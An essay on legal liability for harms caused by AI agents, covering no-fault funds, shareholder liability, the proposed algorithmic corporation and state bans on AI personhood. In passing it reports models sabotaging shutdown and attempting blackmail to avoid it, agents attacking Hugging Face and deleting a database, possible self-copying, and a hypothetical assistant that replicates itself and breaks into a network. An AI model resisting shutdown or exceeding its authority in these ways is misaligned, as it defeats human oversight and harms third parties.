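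A public fund could pay where insurers will not. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes no-fault schemes that would compensate victims of AI agents quickly, without proof of who was to blame. Such a fund would help the neighbours after the fire, but it would not make the distributor buy the safeguard unless companies with riskier agents had to pay more into the fund.

### Making the owners pay

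The law could instead remove limited liability for torts. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay whatever tort damages the company cannot, in proportion to their shares. After the $10 million fire, the subsidiary would pay $500,000 and leave $9.5 million unpaid. Someone with 10% of the shares would owe $950,000, and someone with 0.01% would owe $950. Lenders and suppliers could not collect from shareholders, because they can protect themselves by contract. Until 1931, California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings for ordinary debts as well as torts.

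In the best-known defence of limited liability, published in 1985, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that it lets people own small stakes in many companies without watching each one closely. If every shareholder could owe the company's whole debt, investors would also have to find out how rich the other shareholders were, since the richest would probably end up paying. Shares would be worth different amounts to different people, and the stock market would work badly.

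Hansmann and Kraakman's rule avoids much of this problem, because nobody pays another shareholder's portion. But collecting $950 from each of thousands of people, some of them abroad, is expensive. Investors with money might also sell risky shares to people who have no money.

None of these difficulties is serious when one company owns another. The distributor holds all the shares in its subsidiary, already knows what the agent does, and would be the only defendant. Easterbrook and Fischel themselves thought that many benefits of limited liability do not extend to parents and subsidiaries, as Akey and Appel note. They also expected managers to insure a company against large claims, because managers stand to lose their jobs if it fails. That is less reassuring when the manager is an AI agent. Making parent companies pay for the torts of AI-run subsidiaries, while still protecting ordinary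 shareholders, would therefore give up very little of what Easterbrook and Fischel were defending.

### Making the controllers pay

Another possibility is to hold whoever controls the agent liable, whether or not they own the company. This would reach a founder who has left the company but kept the password. The difficulty, as *Bestfoods* shows, is that if only active control counts, the distributor can reduce its risk by supervising less.

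The broadest test that the Supreme Court rejected in 1998 would avoid this problem, because under it a parent would be liable if it could have controlled the subsidiary. The distributor would gain nothing by ignoring an agent it could switch off. But a bank that could cut off the subsidiary's credit might also be liable, and so might the model's developer, which can usually suspend a customer's account. Banks and developers would charge for the risk or refuse to deal with small companies. A legislature could limit these effects by imposing liability only on those who can change the agent's instructions or stop it directly, although that would still include many developers.

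### Risks too large to insure

None of these rules works for an accident so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gabriel Weil, who warned that some harms by AI agents might leave nobody liable, proposes using punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss). Courts would add them when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running such a risk, to account for the catastrophe that could have happened.

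Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm that nobody could pay for. That risk costs an average of $100,000 a year. If the system also has a 1% chance each year of causing a related accident that costs $1 million, a court could add $10 million to the damages the developer owes for the smaller accident. The developer would then pay an extra $100,000 a year on average, which equals the cost of the larger risk it had been imposing on others without paying for it.

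The arithmetic is simple, but a jury cannot look up the one-in-a-million figure, and experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. The method also does nothing about a system that gives no warning before the catastrophe. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards should seldom reach ten times the victim's loss, but this one does. Weil would change the rule about conduct and require developers to carry insurance, since a company worth $500,000 could not pay a $10 million award in full. But some states, including California, do not allow insurance to cover punitive damages.

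## A proposed company run by AI and owned by people: the algorithmic corporation

Insurance, minimum capital and liability for owners help victims only if they can find out whose agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, expect this to become very difficult. As a remedy, they propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run.

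The paper illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. Someone taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent whose name appears in the logs.

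This is still mostly a prediction. Nobody disputed which agent had deleted PocketOS's database, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own systems. But each of those cases involved one operator. A victim would have a much harder time establishing who was responsible if the agents came from four companies and each company blamed the others.

### Which AI did it, and whose was it?

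Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. One part is "thin" identity, which links an AI's actions to a human who may have to answer for them, much as banks must identify their customers. It won't develop by itself, because people who fear lawsuits prefer agents that are hard to trace, and copying an agent is far easier than forging a passport.

"Thick" identity sorts AI models and copies into separate, lasting agents with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that did wrong. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the need for this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for everything and Betty doesn't care about her, nothing deters Betty. If each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one of them deters neither. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face pose the same problem, since a penalty on one copy might not deter the rest.

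They want thick identity because they doubt that holding humans liable will be enough. When a shop employee attacks a customer, the law punishes the employee and sometimes the shop. It punishes the employee because he knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it. An AI agent makes many decisions that its user never sees, and checking them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

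### Tracing a $100 purchase

An A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. The state would enter it in a public register under a unique number. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

The register would also hold the company's public key, one half of a pair of linked codes. Whoever has the other half, the private key, can sign a message, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature. Websites already prove their identity to browsers this way. The owner would give the private key to an AI manager, which could then spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager could also issue sub-keys, which Arbel and colleagues call tokens, to give other agents narrower powers.

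Suppose a woman puts $5,000 into an A-corp that runs her household errands. The AI manager gives one agent a sub-key for purchases of up to $100 and tells it to replace the internet router only if the old one breaks. The old one works perfectly, but the agent orders a new one for $100 on credit. When the company refuses to pay, the seller can trace the order in four steps:

1. The order has a signature made with the sub-key. Before shipping, the seller's software checked the signature and saw that the sub-key was valid for purchases of up to $100.
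2. The company's records show that its AI manager issued the sub-key using the company's private key.
3. The register shows which company that private key belongs to.
4. The company's entry leads to the owner, although the seller might need a court order to learn her name.

The company owes the $100. It can't argue that the agent exceeded its instructions, because the law would not treat the agent as separate from the company. The owner isn't personally liable, but her company has $100 less.

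If the agent had tried to spend $101, the check would have failed and the seller would have known not to ship. This improves on present law. If the register had shown a $5,000 limit for the hotel's agent, the wholesaler's program would have rejected the $300,000 order for lamps, and nobody would have had to argue about apparent authority. The limits need careful drafting, because a cap of $100 per purchase would still allow a hundred purchases in an afternoon.

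The rule is harsher when an outsider hijacks an agent by planting instructions in a web page. UETA leaves it unclear whether the resulting order binds the user, but the A-corp rule would bind the company because the signature is real. That protects sellers and gives owners a good reason to keep the limits low.

Keys are much less useful when an agent harms someone without making a deal. An agent that breaks into a network has no reason to sign anything, and Arbel and colleagues write that without its certificate an A-corp has, "as far as law is concerned, done nothing". Taken literally, this would excuse the company in their story about the defence contractor. They clearly do not intend that, since they also expect A-corps to pay for torts. The proposal therefore needs another rule making an A-corp answer for whatever its agents do, whether or not they sign for it.

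They also accept that people with something to hide would not register voluntarily, so they would eventually require any AI agent that takes economically significant actions to work through an A-corp, and require businesses to check the agent's credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. A company that rents out computers would then have to know which A-corp was renting them, which might be the best way to trace a break-in. The requirement could begin with finance, health care and driving.

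### Limited liability for the owners

Arbel and colleagues would let the owners of an A-corp keep limited liability, for two reasons. First, an owner often can't prevent the harm, and making her pay when she can't would deter nothing and might seem unfair. Second, limited liability would attract people to the new form, as it attracts them to ordinary companies.

They add that existing law would still hold many owners liable who deserve it, through claims over the owners' own conduct, veil piercing and the recovery of money improperly taken from the company. They want judges to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps.

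Suppose the household company buys uncertified batteries for an electric bicycle, and they start a fire that does $400,000 of damage to a neighbour's house. The neighbour could get the owner's name from the register within days, but the company has only $5,000. Piercing the veil would be difficult, because the signed records that identify the owner also prove that she kept her money separate. If she had done little more than tap "Yes", it would be hard to show that she was careless. She has taken no money out of the company, so there is none to recover from her. The neighbour would bear the remaining $395,000 of the loss.

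The first reason for limited liability does not account for some of the owner's choices. She may be unable to stop a particular purchase, but she decides whether to run the agent, which model to use and whether to insure it. If she had to pay for the fire, she would give up an agent whose average harm exceeded its benefit, even if no precaution could make it safer.

The second reason is convincing only while registration is voluntary. Anyone can already run an agent through an ordinary limited liability company, so hardly anyone would choose an A-corp that exposed them to more risk. Once registration is compulsory, people no longer need an incentive to register.

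Arbel and colleagues say they "are not dogmatists about limited liability". If experience shows that owners should pay more, they would make veil-piercing easier, strengthen respondeat superior or, as a last resort, remove limited liability. They propose no figure for minimum capital. They expect careful businesses to refuse to deal with an A-corp that could not cover its debts, but this does not help the neighbour, who did not choose to deal with the company.

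### The Roman peculium

Limiting liability to a fund that someone else manages is an old idea. Under Roman law, a slave had no legal personality but could trade with a fund called the peculium, which the master provided. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe two claims a creditor could bring against the master. If the slave's deal concerned the fund, the master owed no more than the fund was worth, but he owed the whole debt if the slave had acted on his direct orders.

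An A-corp would divide liability in much the same way, with the owner risking only what she put in unless she had ordered the wrong herself. But Roman law also had a stricter rule for businesses, under which a master who appointed a slave to manage a shop was generally liable in full for the shop's contracts, because customers had relied on that appointment when dealing with the manager. Someone who puts an AI agent in charge of a company looks more like this master than like one who let a slave trade on the side.

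The peculium is an even weaker precedent for accidents. When a slave damaged someone's property, the master usually had to pay for the damage or hand over the slave to the victim. Handing over the slave was cruel, but it was a loss to the master, whereas a program's owner can hand over a copy and lose nothing.

### Can losing money deter an AI?

Arbel and colleagues also answer the neighbour's problem by arguing that the AI manager would try to prevent the fire. Whatever an AI agent is trying to achieve, it needs money and, above all, computing power. If a court takes these away, the agent is less likely to reach its goal, so a capable agent will avoid actions that lead to lawsuits. They call this the resource constraint thesis, and it doesn't require the agent to be conscious or feel fear.

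They think it would also produce thick identity without anyone having to look inside the models. An AI manager that gave its private key to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it would share broad powers only with agents whose goals matched its own. A manager that chose badly would run out of money, and its company would disappear. The surviving companies would each behave like a single agent with consistent goals. That seems plausible, but a company could be consistent without being honest, and would still survive if it cheated its customers and was never caught.

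For the threat of losing money to work, several things must be true of the agent's goals and circumstances:

- The goal has to outlast the lawsuit. An agent told to book one flight will have finished years before a court takes anything.
- The company must have enough to lose. An AI manager with $5,000 has as little reason to pay for a $200,000 safeguard as a human owner with $5,000.
- The money has to stay in the company. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner might take out all the assets as dividends and close it. An owner who emptied the account every night would remove the AI's reason to be careful along with the victim's compensation.
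- The agent must be unable to carry on elsewhere. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite research that Anthropic published in October on whether AI models could copy themselves without access to a data centre. If they can, closing a company's account with its computing supplier may not stop them.

The evidence that models respond to penalties is suggestive but limited. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which visitors can change the legal consequences and watch language models change their decisions. This shows that a model takes a penalty into account when a scenario describes one, but not that it would do so during a months-long task, when the penalty is uncertain and nobody has mentioned it.

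The paper's other evidence is more troubling because it shows models resisting shutdown. When Palisade Research tested whether models would let themselves be switched off, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that this was their only copy and they would never run again, those that had already resisted did so more often. The models were clearly responding to the stated consequences, but they did so by resisting the penalty. In other experiments, models tried blackmail to avoid a shutdown.

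In June, the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to AI-run companies on the grounds that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy "would presumably be willing to do anything to avoid that fate" (quoted by Pearson (2026), in *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*). Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent with a legal way to earn money has less to gain from going rogue. That is a reasonable answer when a company is doing well, but a poor one when it faces a judgment larger than its assets, because obeying the law would no longer save it.

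Agents can also misjudge what they stand to gain. Many of OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face for answers they already had. The model that ran Anthropic's office shop also didn't guard its resources very well, although newer models are much more capable.

*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) is sympathetic to the idea but says that much more work is needed on when legal incentives would influence an AI system. That uncertainty weakens the case for limited liability. If the law protects the owner on the assumption that the AI will be careful, and money turns out not to influence the AI, nobody has a strong reason to prevent harms such as a fire.

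### Keeping the duties between humans

Many lawyers would disregard the AI's own incentives. In 2015 Jack Balkin, who later co-wrote the article on "risky agents without intentions", argued that the main legal question should be which people hold the rights and owe the duties when a robot or an AI system does good or harm. On this view, a court should hold liable the person or company best placed to prevent the harm.

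Arbel and colleagues reply that sometimes no human is well placed to prevent the harm. But a developer can retrain the model, which a court can't do. Making developers pay for accidents would give them a reason to change what their agents pursue, which is more direct than confiscating an agent's money and hoping the agent changes its behavior. Arbel and colleagues' reply is stronger where the developer is abroad or insolvent, or released the model for anyone to modify.

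Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to identify the responsible humans without treating the AI as a person. A court would examine how the system pursues goals, what it can predict and what safety features it has, and use these as evidence of what the people behind it intended and foresaw, and how much care they took. It would then determine what the developers, deployers and users each contributed and divide the blame among them. This would help victims who can't prove fault, but it wouldn't help them recover money from a defendant who can't pay.

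Blycha and colleagues would keep a register but not create the new company. AI agents would be "legal objects", a kind of registered property, each tied to one or more identified people or companies. Software would check an agent's authority before it acted, and the responsible person could revoke that authority. This would provide most of what Arbel and colleagues want from thin identity without giving owners any new protection from liability. A government could therefore adopt the register and the keys now and decide separately how much the owners should pay.

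### State laws against AI personality

Some American legislators want to rule out legal status for AI. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws denying that AI can be a legal person, and Alexander and Caviola count similar bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho's law was mainly a response to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. Tennessee's, which became law in April 2026, is more specific and excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of a person, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March.

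Sponsors of bans on AI personhood have given various reasons, some of them religious. The one most relevant to commercial disputes came from Oklahoma, where the sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That worry is sensible, but a ban does little about it. A company that wants to avoid paying for accidents can instead put its software in a subsidiary with $5,000, since a subsidiary is already a legal person in every state.

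For the same reason, these laws would not stop an A-corp. The company would be the legal person, and the AI systems inside it would have no legal status. Alexander and Caviola note that the bans do not settle whether software may run a company. Company law might be more of an obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

Bills in Ohio and Missouri go further. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company. The bill filed in the Missouri Senate has a similar ban on company roles. In Tennessee, sponsors also complained about companies appointing AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Such bans would rule out A-corps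 as Arbel and colleagues describe them, but an owner could easily evade them by appointing herself manager and approving whatever the software suggested.

The Ohio bill's rules on who pays for harm may matter more than its ban. The bill would make an AI system's owner or user responsible for harm the system causes, and it defines owners to include anyone who deploys or operates the system. A claimant could also pierce the corporate veil for violations of the bill if, for example, someone intentionally underfunded an AI-related shell company to avoid paying damages. That ground is closer to Judge Keating's dissent in the taxi case than to the majority opinion. It would help the owner of the workshop that burned down, since the flower-shop chain put $5,000 behind each purchasing agent. But the workshop owner would have to prove intent, and the chain would say it chose $5,000 because the agents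 needed no more.

Another ground is that a parent company controlled the AI's deployment or risk decisions while using layers of companies to shield itself. This ground gives a parent some reason to supervise less, as does the rule for polluters in *Bestfoods*.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has moved in the opposite direction. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents, with human shareholders optional. El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* ("Milei and his plan to create a 'laboratory of artificial impunity'", 2026) reports that President Javier Milei was still promising limited liability for AI companies in September, during a visit to New York.

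Under the bill, such a company would be liable with its assets for harm its agents cause, and would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel and colleagues approve of the first rule but call the second "a label, not a leash." They argue that without a register of keys and disclosed owners, a victim may never discover which company's agent did the damage.

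More broadly, Harari fears that legal personality would give AI a "master key" to the financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better if they have names and assets that courts can reach. Their answer deals better with fraud than with a gradual loss of human control. An A-corp that never broke the law could still become very rich, and its AI manager would decide how to spend the money. Arbel and colleagues would rely on taxes, and on voters, who could tie a company's permitted size to its safety record or keep AI out of critical industries. That assumes governments would act before the companies had enough money to influence them.

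Human owners provide some protection because they can take the profits or close the company. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki treated the exclusion of humans as a separate part of the threat from companies run by programs. An A-corp would exclude humans from management but not from ownership. Owners provide less protection if they never look at what the company does.

Even under Argentina's bill, the most autonomous type of company would need a human representative to sign certain documents and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*). If that liability covers only the debts of setting the company up, the promoter would not be liable for a fire two years later.
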